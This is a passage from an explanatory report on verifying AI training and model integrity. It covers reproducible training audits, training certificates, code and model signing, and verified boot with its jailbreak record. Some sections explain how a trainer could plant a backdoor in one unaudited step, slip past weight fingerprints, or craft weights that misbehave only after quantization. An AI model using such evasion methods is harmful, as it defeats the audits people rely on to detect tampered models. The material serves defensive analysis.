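At every step, the software also hashes the data, weights, gradients and optimizer state (running averages that help set the size of the next adjustment). Gensyn published these hashes along with the training data, the code and a checkpoint of the weights from every hundredth step.

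To audit a step, one computer does the work of all 48 GPUs in turn, adding the results in the order the cluster used. It then updates the weights and checks its hash against the published one. The audit program runs on NVIDIA GPUs, Apple's chips and ordinary processors. Judging by the cluster's speed, auditing a typical step would take about 22 minutes on one of the H100 data-center GPUs that Gensyn used, and much longer on a laptop. An auditor who picks a step between two checkpoints would presumably also have to replay the steps since the earlier checkpoint.

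Gensyn trained Open-1B, a model with 1.61 billion weights, on 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps. The training took 27.8 days of computing over 29.5 days. Engineering problems split the run into seven segments. Each new segment repeated some steps from the one before, and the engineers compared the hashes to check that the results matched.

### The cost in speed and quality

Donaghy and colleagues compared their software with PyTorch, the most widely used machine-learning framework, set up for speed and running the same model on the same data. They left out the time spent on hashing, although the real run hashed every step. The table's ratios for hashed runs were calculated from speeds they report separately.

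| | One machine (8 GPUs) | Six machines (48 GPUs) |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch, tokens per second | 288,000 | 1,136,000 |
| Gensyn without hashing, tokens per second | 42,100 | 217,500 |
| Slowdown | 6.8 times | 5.2 times |
| Gensyn with hashing at every step, tokens per second | 40,000 | 169,400 |
| Slowdown | 7.2 times | 6.7 times |

The gap narrowed on six machines partly because PyTorch lost a third of its efficiency there. The machines communicated over a slow network, which holds back a fast program more than a slow one. On a better network, the slowdown might stay closer to what it was on one machine. Hashing added about six seconds to every step, and Gensyn hopes to remove nearly all of that by computing the hashes on the GPUs.

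Reproducibility also lowered quality somewhat, though indirectly. Gensyn's operations were 12.2 times slower than PyTorch's in the usual 16-bit format on one machine, so the engineers trained with 8-bit numbers in most of the network. The lower precision made training unstable after about 2,000 steps in early trials, and the engineers had to change how they scaled the weights.

By the end of training, Open-1B's loss was about 0.2 nats higher than that of the same model trained with 16-bit numbers in PyTorch. Loss measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, and a gap of 0.2 nats (natural-log units) means that Open-1B gave the correct token a probability about 18% lower on (geometric) average. The slow pace also limited how much data Gensyn could use. Open-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of benchmarks, against 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B, an open model of similar size trained on ten times as many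 tokens.

Reproducible training can probably be done with less slowdown than Open-1B's, because Gensyn chose the hard task of matching results on Apple laptops and ordinary processors. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites work that fixed the order of sums on GPUs and reduced the speed of matrix multiplication by only about 20%. *CertiSum* (2026) reports a method that gives identical training results on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs, however the work is divided among them, and is often faster than ordinary 16-bit training. At least some of that speed comes from a more compact number format, so the comparison does not show that reproducibility causes no slowdown.

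### What auditors would catch

Replaying all of Open-1B would take a single H100 more than three years at the cluster's pace, so nobody is likely to do it alone. Gensyn proposes that many people each check a few steps and together cover the run. As with Debian's rebuilders, everyone else then has to trust that enough of those people did the work honestly.

Suppose the trainer secretly altered *m* of the *n* steps, and auditors check *k* steps chosen at random. Each audit misses the altered steps with probability 1 − *m/n*, so the chance that at least one audit finds something is

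1 − (1 − *m/n*)ᵏ

For Open-1B, *n* is 80,957. If auditors make 1,000 checks and the trainer altered 100 steps, they have a 71% chance of finding at least one. If the trainer altered a single step, the chance is only 1.2%. A 95% chance of finding it would take about 243,000 random checks, three times the number of steps in the run. If the auditors instead divided the steps among themselves, 80,957 checks without overlap would certainly find it.

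A single altered step can matter a great deal. A dishonest trainer could replace the weights with entirely different ones in one step and then continue honestly, and every other step would pass. Someone comparing the published checkpoints might notice such a large jump, but a smaller change would be harder to see. Donaghy and colleagues warn that a few examples in the training data are enough to plant a back door, and most steps of Open-1B had room for 1,152 sequences of text. Later training might weaken what the model learned in that step, but the trainer could choose one of the last steps.

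If auditors checked every step and every hash matched, they would have shown that the declared data and recipe produced these weights, with no hidden examples added during training. This is the most a reproducible build can show about a program, and no one can show it for the models most people use.

RepOps, which Donaghy and colleagues describe as proprietary, is a weak point in the audit. The original run and the audits use the same library, so a fault or a deliberate trick in it could affect all of them, much as Thompson's corrupt compiler would pass from one build to the next. Writing an independent library that followed the same rules and got the same bits would remove much of this worry.

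A complete match would not show that the model is safe either. Gensyn's dataset contains 332 million documents, mostly web pages, and a person who glanced at one every second would need more than ten years to get through them. An auditor can be certain which data went in, but nobody can reliably work out from a dataset what a model will learn from it. Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that an audit does not remove biases, but they go too far in claiming that it lets an auditor be "absolutely certain which biases may be present".

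### Spot checks while the model trains

Other researchers have tried to check training without rebuilding the model exactly. In proof-of-learning, which Hengrui Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021, the trainer keeps frequent checkpoints as evidence and a verifier repeats selected stretches of training between them. The repeated calculation will not normally give the same bits, so the verifier has to accept a near match, which leaves room for small changes. According to *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026), saving so many checkpoints also makes the method impractical for large models. A later method relies on models briefly overfitting to text they have just seen. It can provide evidence that the trainer used the declared data, but it is poor at detecting undeclared extra data.

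Liu and Sharma's system produces a certificate during training. For each step, it records a hash of the data and fingerprints of the weights and the optimizer's state before and after the update. Then it decides at random whether to replay the step. The draw depends on the recorded values, so the trainer cannot tell beforehand which steps the system will replay. In tests, it replayed about 1% of steps. A trainer also cannot keep restarting until the draw is lucky, because the verifier counts an abandoned attempt as a failure.

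To save time, the fingerprint multiplies each row of weights by a set of fixed random directions and hashes the results, rather than hashing every weight separately. Suppose a row has the weights 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and the only direction amounts to adding them up, which gives 0.8. If a dishonest trainer raises the first weight by 0.1, the total and the fingerprint change, unless the trainer also lowers the others by a total of 0.1. In general, a change that escapes *l* random directions has to alter at least *l* + 1 weights in some row. When the system replays a step, it also compares one randomly chosen weight exactly, and this is more likely to catch a trainer who has altered more weights.

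The proof gives only a weak guarantee against a careful cheat, since *l* + 1 weights may be a tiny fraction of a model with billions. Liu and Sharma therefore attacked the fingerprint themselves. On a model with 100 million weights, they searched for changes that would alter its responses to chosen inputs without affecting the fingerprint or its responses to ordinary text. Changes large enough to matter also damaged its ordinary responses and still showed up in the fingerprint. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one kind of attack, tried by the people who designed the defense.

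The system adds far less overhead than Gensyn's. Training a model with 2.02 billion weights on two GPUs took at most 1.19 times as long as usual and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. These conditions are favorable because GPUs that share a model spend time waiting for each other, and the extra copying can happen during the wait. The system also does not need different kinds of hardware to produce identical bits, since it replays each step on the machine doing the training.

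As in Open-1B, random replays can miss tampering confined to a few steps. If the fingerprints reveal nothing and the system replays 1% of steps, it will replay a single altered step 1% of the time, and at least one of 100 altered steps 63% of the time. Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection of data tampering at the scale used in published poisoning attacks, but their tests spread the tampering evenly over the run. It would be harder to catch if the trainer concentrated it in a few steps.

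The system also requires trust in a checking program that runs on the trainer's own computer, where the trainer controls everything else. Liu and Sharma disguise the program's code to make it hard to read or modify, and they state that they assume the trainer cannot forge, extract or change it. A cryptographic proof that the program ran correctly would remove this assumption, but they chose disguised code because it is faster. The system lets the trainer keep the training method secret. The trainer may also withhold the data, though outsiders can then check fewer claims. With Open-1B everything is public, and an auditor does not have to trust any program on Gensyn's computers.

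### Distance from the largest models

Gensyn's speed figures imply that training Open-1B took about 4.5 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from 2024, on 16,384 GPUs using about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, more than 8,000 times as many. Liu and Sharma's largest test used two GPUs. Training a model like Llama 3.1 405B costs an estimated $60 million to $120 million, so a fivefold slowdown would add hundreds of millions of dollars. An independent rebuild would cost about as much as the slowed training run. Drexel and colleagues could rebuild Arch's packages on a refurbished PC, but hardly anyone outside the largest companies could retrain a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B.

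Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argue in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a June 2026 preprint, that an auditor can verify training at this scale without a cluster. In their design, the trainer publishes hashes of intermediate results during the run, and devices on the network record what the machines send each other. When an auditor challenges a step, the trainer repeats it and produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the calculation followed the declared procedure without revealing the weights or the model's design. The trainer must be able to repeat its calculations exactly, but only on its own hardware. In an eight-GPU test with a Llama model of 7 billion weights, this slowed training by 1.6% to 8.2%.

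Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate the total cost to the trainer at 2% to 10% for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, but nobody has built the system. One common way of splitting a large model among GPUs would cost more, because the existing deterministic settings cut the communication speed it relies on by 64% to 89%. Storing the weights from only the last 100 steps would take 81 terabytes, which is modest for a company that trains such models. They think a working proof of concept is about three years away, and they list 13 unsolved problems.

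Their design does not yet cover several techniques that the largest models now depend on. It omits mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small part of their weights for each token, and training spread over several data centers. It also omits reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model improves by generating answers and receiving scores for them. Open-1B's published run has no such stage either. Rebuilding a model trained this way would mean reproducing every answer it generated during that stage, as well as the training steps that used them.

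Reinforcement learning gives developers their own reason to solve part of this problem. One program generates the model's answers and another trains the model on them. If rounding makes the two programs compute different probabilities for the same answer, training optimizes for a slightly different goal from the one the developers specified. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* describes the training system for DeepSeek-V4, a large Chinese model, as deterministic from end to end.

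This may help DeepSeek's engineers find bugs, but it does not let anyone else rebuild the model. DeepSeek publishes its weights, but Donaghy and colleagues point out that developers of open-weight models typically withhold some of their data and methods. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also withhold the weights of their flagship models, so an outsider would have nothing to compare a rebuild with.

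## Code signing: showing who approved a file

Few people rebuild the programs and models they use, so most rely on the publisher's digital signature, which their machines usually check automatically. A valid signature shows who signed a file and that the file has not changed since, but the file can still be badly written, insecure or malicious.

### Certificates

Anyone can check an RSA signature with the publisher's public numbers, which were 3 and 33 in the earlier example. But an impostor could announce a different pair of numbers and claim to be the publisher. Certificates address this problem. A certificate is a short file that links a publisher's name to its public key, and a company known as a certificate authority signs it after checking who the applicant is. Kim, Kwon and Dumitras (2017), in *Certified Malware*, describe how signing works on Windows:

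1. The publisher generates a secret key and a matching public key, and a certificate authority issues a certificate for the public key.
2. The publisher computes the program's hash and signs it with the secret key.
3. The publisher sends a hash to a time-stamping authority, which adds the current time and signs the two together.
4. The publisher distributes the program with the signature, certificate and timestamp.
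5. The user's machine computes the hash again and checks the signature with the public key in the certificate. It then checks the authority's signature on the certificate. If another authority vouches for that authority, the machine follows the chain upwards until it reaches a root certificate, which is one it already trusts.

In 2017, Windows 10 came with 28 root certificates for code signing, belonging to 14 authorities. Any authority can issue a certificate in any publisher's name, so one authority's mistake affects everybody. In January 2001, the authority VeriSign issued two certificates in the name of Microsoft Corporation to someone who falsely claimed to work there.

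### Timestamps and revocation

Certificates typically last one to three years, but people use programs for much longer. A timestamp on the signature shows that the publisher signed the program while the certificate was valid, so machines can keep accepting the program after the certificate expires.

If a publisher loses control of its secret key, the authority should revoke the certificate. Machines check for this by downloading a list of revoked certificates or by querying the authority's server. The authority also chooses the date the revocation takes effect, and programs with earlier timestamps remain valid.

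Suppose an authority issues a certificate in January, a thief copies the key in March, and the publisher notices in September. If the authority revokes the certificate from September, everything the thief signed before then still passes the check. If it revokes the certificate from January, all the legitimate programs the publisher signed with it fail too. March would be the right date, but the authority may not know when the theft happened.

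### Stuxnet, Flame and SolarWinds

Attackers have defeated code signing by stealing a key, by forging a certificate and by tampering with a program before its publisher signed it.

The attackers behind Stuxnet, a worm that targeted industrial control systems, used stolen keys. They signed a driver, a program that Windows loads into the core of the operating system, with a certificate belonging to the Taiwanese chip company Realtek. According to a timeline from UT Austin, they signed it on January 25, 2010, and VeriSign revoked the certificate on July 16. The next day a Stuxnet driver appeared with a valid certificate belonging to another Taiwanese company, JMicron. ESET's *A few facts about Win32/Stuxnet CVE-2010-2568* (2010) matched the certificate to JMicron's genuine drivers and concluded that someone had stolen it.

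According to Securelist's *Stuxnet signed certificates frequently asked questions*, revoking the certificates only stopped the attackers from signing more drivers, and the drivers they had already signed still loaded without a warning.

The attackers behind Flame, malware discovered in 2012, forged a certificate instead. Certificate authorities also sign hashes, and one of Microsoft's licensing services still used MD5, an old hash function for which researchers had published a way to make two certificates with the same hash. Microsoft's *Flame malware collision attack explained* (2012) describes the attack. The attackers could get a genuine certificate from the service, but Windows Vista and later versions would reject it for signing programs because it contained a restriction those versions did not recognize. The service used predictable serial numbers and dates, so the attackers could work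 out what their next certificate would contain and prepare a second one with the same MD5 hash but without the restriction. Once the service had signed the genuine certificate, its signature was also valid on the forged one.

Flame's program files then appeared to come from Microsoft on every version of Windows. Microsoft responded by invalidating every certificate associated with the licensing service, including those the attackers had not used.

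Attackers put a back door into Orion, SolarWinds software that many US government agencies used to manage their networks. They installed a tool called Sunspot on a machine that built Orion. The security company CrowdStrike found that Sunspot waited until Orion was compiling and then replaced one source file with a version that contained the back door (reprinted in Schneier on Security, *Injecting a Backdoor into SolarWinds Orion*, 2021). Sunspot also had safeguards to keep the build from failing, because a failure might have alerted the developers. SolarWinds then signed the result and sent it to customers as an ordinary update (Krebs on Security, 2021), so the attackers did not need to steal a key or forge a signature.

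In the SolarWinds case, the signature correctly showed that the file came from SolarWinds and that nobody had changed it after the company signed it. A stricter signature check would not have caught the tampering, which happened before signing, but an independent rebuild could have.

### How much malware carries a valid signature

Kim and colleagues were the first to measure this kind of abuse systematically. They started with digitally signed files that Symantec's antivirus software had flagged on customers' computers, then filtered out adware and other merely unwanted programs. They looked up the rest on VirusTotal, a service that scans files with dozens of antivirus engines, and counted a file as malware only if at least 20 engines flagged it. This left 325 out of 153,853 signed files.

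The 325 included 189 with proper signatures and 136 with defective ones. Most of the defective signatures were copied from legitimate programs, so they did not match the file. Even a copied signature could help an attacker. When the researchers attached copied signatures to known malware, 34 antivirus products stopped detecting some of it.

Kim and colleagues then tried to work out how the attackers had obtained the proper signatures. If a certificate had been used to sign both malware and harmless programs, they inferred that someone had stolen the key or got into the publisher's machines. If it had been used to sign only malware, they inferred that the attackers had obtained it themselves under a false identity. They found 72 certificates that attackers had probably taken control of and 27 that authorities had issued to people impersonating real companies. Eight publishers confirmed the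 abuse, and five of them had not known about it.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues repeated the exercise on a far larger scale in *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem* (2026). They gathered nearly four million signed files from a public malware collection and a security company, and kept those that at least three antivirus engines flagged.

| | Kim and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
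|---|---|---|
| Engines needed to count a file as malicious | 20 | 3 |
| Signed malware | 325 | 1,330,838 |
| Signed malware with a matching signature and a certificate from a trusted authority | 189 | 228,206 |
| Certificates behind those files | 111 | 11,797 |
| Certificates that authorities had revoked | 27 (24%) | 2,072 (18%) |

The different thresholds make the totals hard to compare, but in both studies authorities had revoked only a minority of the certificates. In the newer study, 91,346 malware files still passed Microsoft's signature check when the researchers wrote.

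Some certificates can no longer be revoked. An authority has to sign its revocation notices, and Windows expects it to use the key that issued the certificate. That key has its own certificate, which eventually expires, and some authorities must then destroy the key. After that, nobody can revoke the certificates it issued, but timestamped malware signed with them still has a valid signature. Zhao and colleagues call these "ghost certificates" and found that 3,789 of the 9,725 unrevoked certificates in their malware data met the conditions.

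Attackers also apply for several certificates under nearly identical names, for example by replacing a capital I with a lowercase l. In one case, the certificate authority Sectigo revoked an attacker's first two certificates and then issued the same attacker 16 more.

Both studies began with known malware, so they could not count the attacks that signing prevented and do not show that signing is useless. About 82% of the signed malware in the newer study had signatures that did not match the file or that Windows could not recognize, and Windows warns users about such files. Many attackers therefore had no working key. But the number of malware files signed with certificates from trusted authorities was four times as high in 2017–2023 as in the seven years before.

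### Public logs of signatures

Traditional code signing depends on a secret key, and the owner may not notice when someone steals it. A thief can sign malware on their own computer without leaving a trace on the publisher's. Zhao and colleagues found that the owners of 78% of stolen certificates kept signing harmless programs with them after the theft.

A public log makes the misuse of a key or account visible. Sigstore, a free signing service used mainly for open-source software, combines a log with keys that last only minutes. Sigstore's *Security model* and Sigstore's *Threat Model* explain the process:

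1. A developer logs in with an existing account, such as one at Google or GitHub.
2. The developer's software creates a new pair of keys in memory, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that links the public key to the account.
3. The software signs the file and records the signature and certificate in a public log, which adds the time. Nobody needs the secret key again.
4. The user's software checks that the certificate names the expected account and appears in a public log of certificates. It also checks that the developer signed the file before the certificate expired.

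Sigstore avoids most of the problems with revocation because there is no long-lived key to steal. Attackers who break into a developer's account can still sign malware, but users' software will reject the file unless its signature is in the log. The attackers therefore have to publish evidence of the attack under the developer's name, where the developer can find it.

The log also uses a structure called a Merkle tree to prevent anyone, including its operator, from quietly removing an entry. Suppose the log has four entries. The operator hashes each entry, hashes the first two results together and the last two together, and then combines those into one final hash. Changing or removing any entry changes the final hash, so anyone who kept the old one will notice. The operator can prove that the second entry is in the log by supplying only the hash of the first entry and the combined hash of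 the last two. In a log of a million entries, such a proof takes about 20 hashes.

A log does not stop an attack, and it is of little use if nobody reads it. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes work on a tool that alerts developers when their identity appears in an unexpected entry. Developers had to set up the tool themselves, and a service that would email them alerts was only proposed. People who install a malicious file before anyone reacts remain exposed.

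With a log of signatures, Realtek could have seen its signature on a driver it had not written, months before anyone identified Stuxnet. A log would have done little to expose the SolarWinds attack, because SolarWinds would have logged the tampered update as its own and expected to find it there.

Sigstore's documentation tells users to decide for themselves which identities they trust to sign which files, and the project doesn't claim to show that software is good.

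### Signing a model

The team that trains a model is usually not the team that runs it, as OpenSSF points out, so several parties often handle the weights. A model is also rarely a single file. Large models come with their weights split across several files, plus configuration settings and a tokenizer, which divides text into tokens.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that covers all these files with one signature. The publisher's software computes a hash of each file and puts the hashes in a list called a manifest. The publisher signs the manifest and distributes it as a separate file beside the model. The recipient's software checks the signature, then hashes every file again and compares the results with the manifest.

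If someone changes one weight in a model with 30 weight files, the hash of one file no longer matches the one in the manifest. If they update the manifest to hide this, the signature no longer verifies. The specification lets publishers sign with Sigstore, a company's own certificates or a plain key. Its developers plan to add fields for information such as training data sources.

Hashing a terabyte of weights at 2 gigabytes per second takes more than eight minutes. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that this delay makes checks at every stage impractical on ordinary processors, and proposes hashing on GPUs instead. Every fine-tuned or compressed version also needs a new manifest and signature.

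Publishers have started to adopt the format, but few recipients check signatures automatically. NVIDIA signs the models in its NGC catalog, and HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the specification, says Google's model-sharing site Kaggle is adopting the format too. Red Hat distributes a tool that can check a model's signature before the model starts on a company's servers, but according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), checking signatures on download "remains manual".

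### What a signature on the weights leaves out

A signature on a model's weights does not cover the prompts and other software an operator puts around the model. According to the companies, the prompt changes that made Claude Code worse and led Grok to produce antisemitic output did not alter the weights, so a signature on the weights would have stayed valid.

Some parts of the wrapper come with the model, such as the template that arranges a user's messages into the form the model expects. The OpenSSF format can include these files, but *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) reports that publishers on open model hubs rarely sign the whole release, which lets attackers alter the templates.

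The developer's signature also does not cover versions that other people make from the model. People who run models on their own computers usually use a quantized copy, with the weights rounded to fewer bits, often four, to save memory. The copy has different hashes, so the original signature does not apply to it. Whoever made the copy can sign it, but they could also sign a copy with a back door.

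Users could check a copy by quantizing the original weights again and comparing hashes, much as Debian's rebuilders do with programs. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, investigated whether publishers provide enough information to do this. In August 2026 they examined the 200 most downloaded repositories on the model-sharing site Hugging Face that use GGUF, a common format for quantized models. Two contained no weights. None of the other 198 recorded the compiler, processor type and floating-point settings, and GGUF has no field for them.

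That result measures what publishers disclose, and the copies may still be reproducible. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate eight quantized files from four repositories that did describe their inputs. The published details were not enough to reproduce any of the files in one popular four-bit format. They then supplied two missing details. One was whether the compiler had fused multiplications with additions, which also caused problems for Gensyn. The other, needed only for some models, was the precision of each part of the model. With these, seven of the eight files matched bit for bit on the type of processor found in most PCs.

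One compiler setting made every platform tested produce the same bits, and it made the model only 0.06% worse on a standard measure of how well it predicts text. Liu and Tsai propose that whoever quantizes a model should sign a manifest of all the inputs, including the hash of the original weights, so that anyone can repeat the quantization.

An exact match would still not protect users from a malicious original. An attacker can design weights that behave normally at full precision and misbehave only after quantization. Someone could then quantize them honestly, other people could reproduce the result bit for bit, and every signature would be valid.

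## Verified boot and the record of jailbreaking

A signature protects a machine only if the machine checks it and acts on the result. On many computers the operating system does the checking, so an attacker who controls the operating system can turn the check off. Verified boot starts the checks in the chip, before any other software runs, and stops the machine from starting if a check fails. Phone and console makers have relied on it for about twenty years, and owners, researchers and criminals have attacked it throughout. Its record therefore shows how well this kind of protection works against attackers who have physical possession of the device.

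### From the chip to the operating system

An iPhone starts in three main steps, according to Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices*:

1. When someone turns on the phone, its processor runs the Boot ROM, a short program that the factory writes permanently into the chip. The Boot ROM contains Apple's public key.
2. The Boot ROM checks Apple's signature on the next program, a bootloader called iBoot, and runs it only if the signature is valid.
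3. iBoot does the same for the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the hardware and every other program.

If a check fails, the phone stays in recovery mode until the owner connects it to a computer and restores the factory settings. Apple can update iBoot and the kernel because the phone accepts any version with a valid Apple signature. Nothing checks the Boot ROM, and Apple cannot change it once the chip has left the factory.

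The Android Open Source Project's *Verified Boot* describes a similar chain on Android phones, from the hardware to the system's storage partitions. Hashing several gigabytes at every start would be slow, so these phones check the largest partitions with a hash tree, the structure that Sigstore's log also uses. The maker's software divides a 4-gigabyte system into about a million blocks and combines their hashes, group by group, into a single hash, which the maker signs. The phone can then check each block as it reads it, with only about four short calculations.

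A server could use the same method to check a terabyte of weights while loading them, instead of waiting more than eight minutes for one hash of the whole file. The total work would be about the same, because a server normally loads every weight.

### Counters against older versions

When a maker fixes a flaw, its signature on the flawed version remains valid, so that version still passes every signature check. The Android Open Source Project describes how an attacker who gains temporary control of a phone could install an older version of Android, restart the phone, and use a flaw in the older version to gain lasting control.

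Rollback protection prevents this with a counter. Each signed version carries a number, and the phone stores the highest number it has accepted where any tampering would show. A phone that has stored 3 refuses version 2 but accepts version 4, and then stores 4. According to XDA Developers' *Android Oreo's rollback protection required on phones launching with Android Pie*, Google made the feature compulsory for phones that launched with Android 9.

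The counter works only if makers raise it, and some are reluctant to, according to *verified boot*, documentation from Copperhead, which sells a hardened version of Android. They may want to keep testing older releases on the same phones. Apple uses its own servers to prevent a return to older versions. When an iPhone installs iOS, an Apple server signs that version for that particular phone, and Apple stops signing old versions soon after it releases new ones.

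Rollback protection could interfere with the usual remedy for a bad AI update, which is to return to an earlier version. Anthropic and xAI both repaired their assistants by withdrawing recent prompt changes, and a counter that rose with every release would have blocked this. Android's rule avoids most of the conflict because makers are meant to raise the counter only when they fix a security flaw. Devices can move in either direction between releases with the same counter value.

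### Jailbreaking and rooting

iTnews' *Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with iOS update* (2026) defines a jailbreak as the removal of Apple's software restrictions, which gives the user full administrator access to the phone. Owners can then install programs that Apple has not approved and change system files. On Android this is called rooting, after "root", the name of the administrator account. Many Android makers let owners replace the system without exploiting any flaw. People also speak of jailbreaking a chatbot, which means writing a prompt that gets around its rules, but such a prompt leaves the model's weights as they were.

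A jailbreak that survives a restart has defeated or bypassed the signed boot chain. Most recent jailbreaks do not survive one, so users have to repeat them after each restart.

The table includes only breaks that gave outsiders control over all or much of a system. It omits smaller feats, such as a researcher displaying his own graphics on a Switch 2 in June 2025 (BuzzArena, *Il demande à Codex de jailbreak la Switch 2*).

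| Device or system | Release | First public break | Could an update repair it? | Did it survive a restart? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First iPhone | June 2007 | July 2007 | Yes | Yes |
| Boot ROM, iPhone 4S to X | 2011–2017 | 2019 | No | No |
| Boot ROM, iPhone XS to 11 | 2018–2019 | June 2026 | No | Reportedly |
| iOS 26 | September 2025 | August 2026 | Yes | No |
| iOS 27 on iPhone 18 Pro | Fall 2026 | October 2026, demonstration only | Mostly | Yes |
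| First Android phone (T-Mobile G1) | October 2008 | November 2008 | Yes | Yes |
| Xbox 360 | November 2005 | Early 2007 | Yes | No |
| PlayStation 3 | November 2006 | January 2010 | Partly | From 2011 |
| PlayStation 4 | November 2013 | December 2015 | Yes | No |
| Xbox One (2013 model) | November 2013 | March 2026 | No | No |
| Switch | March 2017 | 2018 | No | No |
| PlayStation 5 | November 2020 | October 2022 | Yes | No |
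| Xbox Series X | November 2020 | None known by March 2026 | | |
| Switch 2 | June 2025 | October 2026 | Yes | No |

The Xbox One lasted longest of the devices that people have jailbroken. In March 2026, security researcher Markus Gaasedelen showed that he could take control of it by disturbing the chip's power supply during start-up (Jacobs, *Hacker unveils exploit that cracks the "unbreakable" Xbox One*, 2026). Microsoft cannot repair the fault because it lies in the boot ROM. The attack requires soldering and can take hours (CNews, *Знаменитую суперзащищенную приставку Xbox One взломали спустя 13 лет после выхода*, 2026).

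Accounts disagree about whether the PlayStation 5's protections have been broken. CNews described the console as unbroken in March 2026, although a public exploit had worked on consoles with older software since October 2022. Barr (2026), in *In the Age of Jailbroken Consoles, Xbox Says the One to Mod First Wins*, reports that owners are modifying the console. CNews may have meant that nobody had broken it completely, since the 2022 exploit left one of its deepest layers of protection intact.

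Sammy Hajhamid published a partial jailbreak of the Switch 2 in October 2026, after about two weeks of work with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It did not reach the kernel or run copied commercial games, according to Comptoir du Hardware's *Pour jailbreaker la Switch 2, il a sorti Codex* (2026). Nintendo closed the flaw about three weeks later, on November 10. By then people could already play Switch 2 games on PCs with emulators, programs that imitate the console, according to KultureGeek's *Nintendo bloque le jailbreak de la Switch 2*. Updating a console cannot recover files that people have already copied from it.

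### How the chain fails

The boot ROM can anchor the chain because nobody can change it, which also makes its mistakes permanent. In June 2026 researchers published a flaw in the boot ROM of the iPhone XS through the iPhone 11. Sims, in *The first unpatchable iPhone exploit in six years*, notes that a flaw published in 2019 affects the iPhone 4S through the iPhone X, so every iPhone from the 4S through the 11 has a fault that Apple can't repair. An attacker needs physical access to the phone to use the 2026 flaw. Sims also reports that software altered through this flaw survives a restart, whereas users of the main tool based on the 2019 flaw had to run it again from a computer each time. Nintendo had a similar problem with the first Switch and could fix it only in consoles it had yet to build, according to Multiplayer.it's *L'ultimo update di Nintendo Switch 2 ha chiuso la falla*.

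Freezing a system early also freezes its undiscovered flaws. Engineers limit the damage by keeping the unchangeable part very small. An AI model's weight file is very large, and nobody can read through it to look for mistakes.

The PlayStation 3's signature scheme needs a fresh random number for every signature, but Sony used the same number repeatedly. In December 2010 a group of hackers showed that outsiders could calculate the secret key from the published signatures. People could then sign their own software, and consoles accepted it as Sony's. The boot ROM worked correctly, but a signature from Sony's key no longer meant that Sony had approved the software.

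Physical access gives attackers more options than a network connection does. Makers sell the device to the person the lock is meant to keep out, who can open it, measure it and try again after each failure. Microsoft had prepared for this with a separate security processor in the Xbox One, but Gaasedelen got past it by working on the electronics.

Most jailbreaks attack software after the device has started. Verified boot checks that a program is the one the maker approved, but an approved program can still mishandle a message or file it receives later. Hajhamid began with a flaw in SmileBASIC 4, a programming app that Nintendo had sold in its online store. Similarly, a user can manipulate a model with a prompt even if a server has checked every bit of its weights.

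### What the locks achieved

The easiest benefit of verified boot to see is that it delays jailbreaks. The first iPhone was jailbroken after a few days, while the Xbox One lasted more than twelve years. iOS 26 went 326 days without a public jailbreak, and the first one covered only phones with chips from 2018 and 2019, according to Letem světem Applem's *iOS 26 má první jailbreak* (2026).

How long a device goes without being jailbroken also depends on how much people want to break in. Microsoft offers a Developer Mode that lets owners run some of their own software, and Windows Central's *The original Xbox One has reportedly been jailbroken* (2026) notes that many users therefore saw no need to hack the console. Developer Mode, as well as the console's engineering, may help explain why the Xbox One lasted twelve years.

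Rising prices for iPhone flaws suggest that breaking into a phone has become harder. Apple's top standard reward for reporting a flaw was $200,000 in 2016, $1 million in 2019 and $2 million from late 2025. HK01's *iPhone 18 Pro完美越獄破防* describes the kind of attack shown on the iPhone 18 Pro as a combination of very rare flaws worth millions of dollars. Prices also reflect government demand, and they can fall. In May 2020 the exploit broker Zerodium stopped buying several kinds of iOS exploit for a few months because it had received too many.

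AI tools may shorten the delays that came from relying on human labor. Calif, the security company that jailbroke the iPhone 18 Pro, had earlier used Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to build an attack on Apple's newest memory protection for Macs in under a week, iTnews reports. The same tools also help Apple. Its iOS 27.2 update, released ten days after Calif's demonstration, fixed most of the flaws involved, and Apple credited Anthropic with three of the update's fixes and OpenAI with four.

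Few owners alter their devices. In February 2013, when jailbreaking was popular, people downloaded one tool more than seven million times in four days, but Apple had by then sold about 500 million iOS devices, roughly 70 for every download. Soha's *Người Việt bẻ khóa iOS 26 thành công* reports that demand among ordinary users has since dropped sharply, as Apple added features that people once jailbroke their phones to get. For the Switch 2, Infobae's *Así es como está Nintendo frenando la piratería y las emulaciones* (2026) gives an unsourced figure of thousands of users. Even 10,000 would be less than 0.1% of the more than 17 million consoles Nintendo had sold by the end of 2025.

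Keeping nearly all devices on approved software may matter more to a maker than stopping every jailbreak, because the maker can then repair a fault across millions of machines within weeks, as Nintendo did. Makers have less control over older devices. In September 2026 Apple fixed a flaw that attackers may already have used, but owners of the iPhone XS and XR, which cannot run current versions of iOS, waited another four weeks for the fix. Makers also cannot easily force an update on people who keep their devices offline to preserve a jailbreak.

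A lock that fails on one phone in 70 still works well for an app store, but it may be useless for an AI model if a single altered copy is dangerous.

### Costs to owners and researchers

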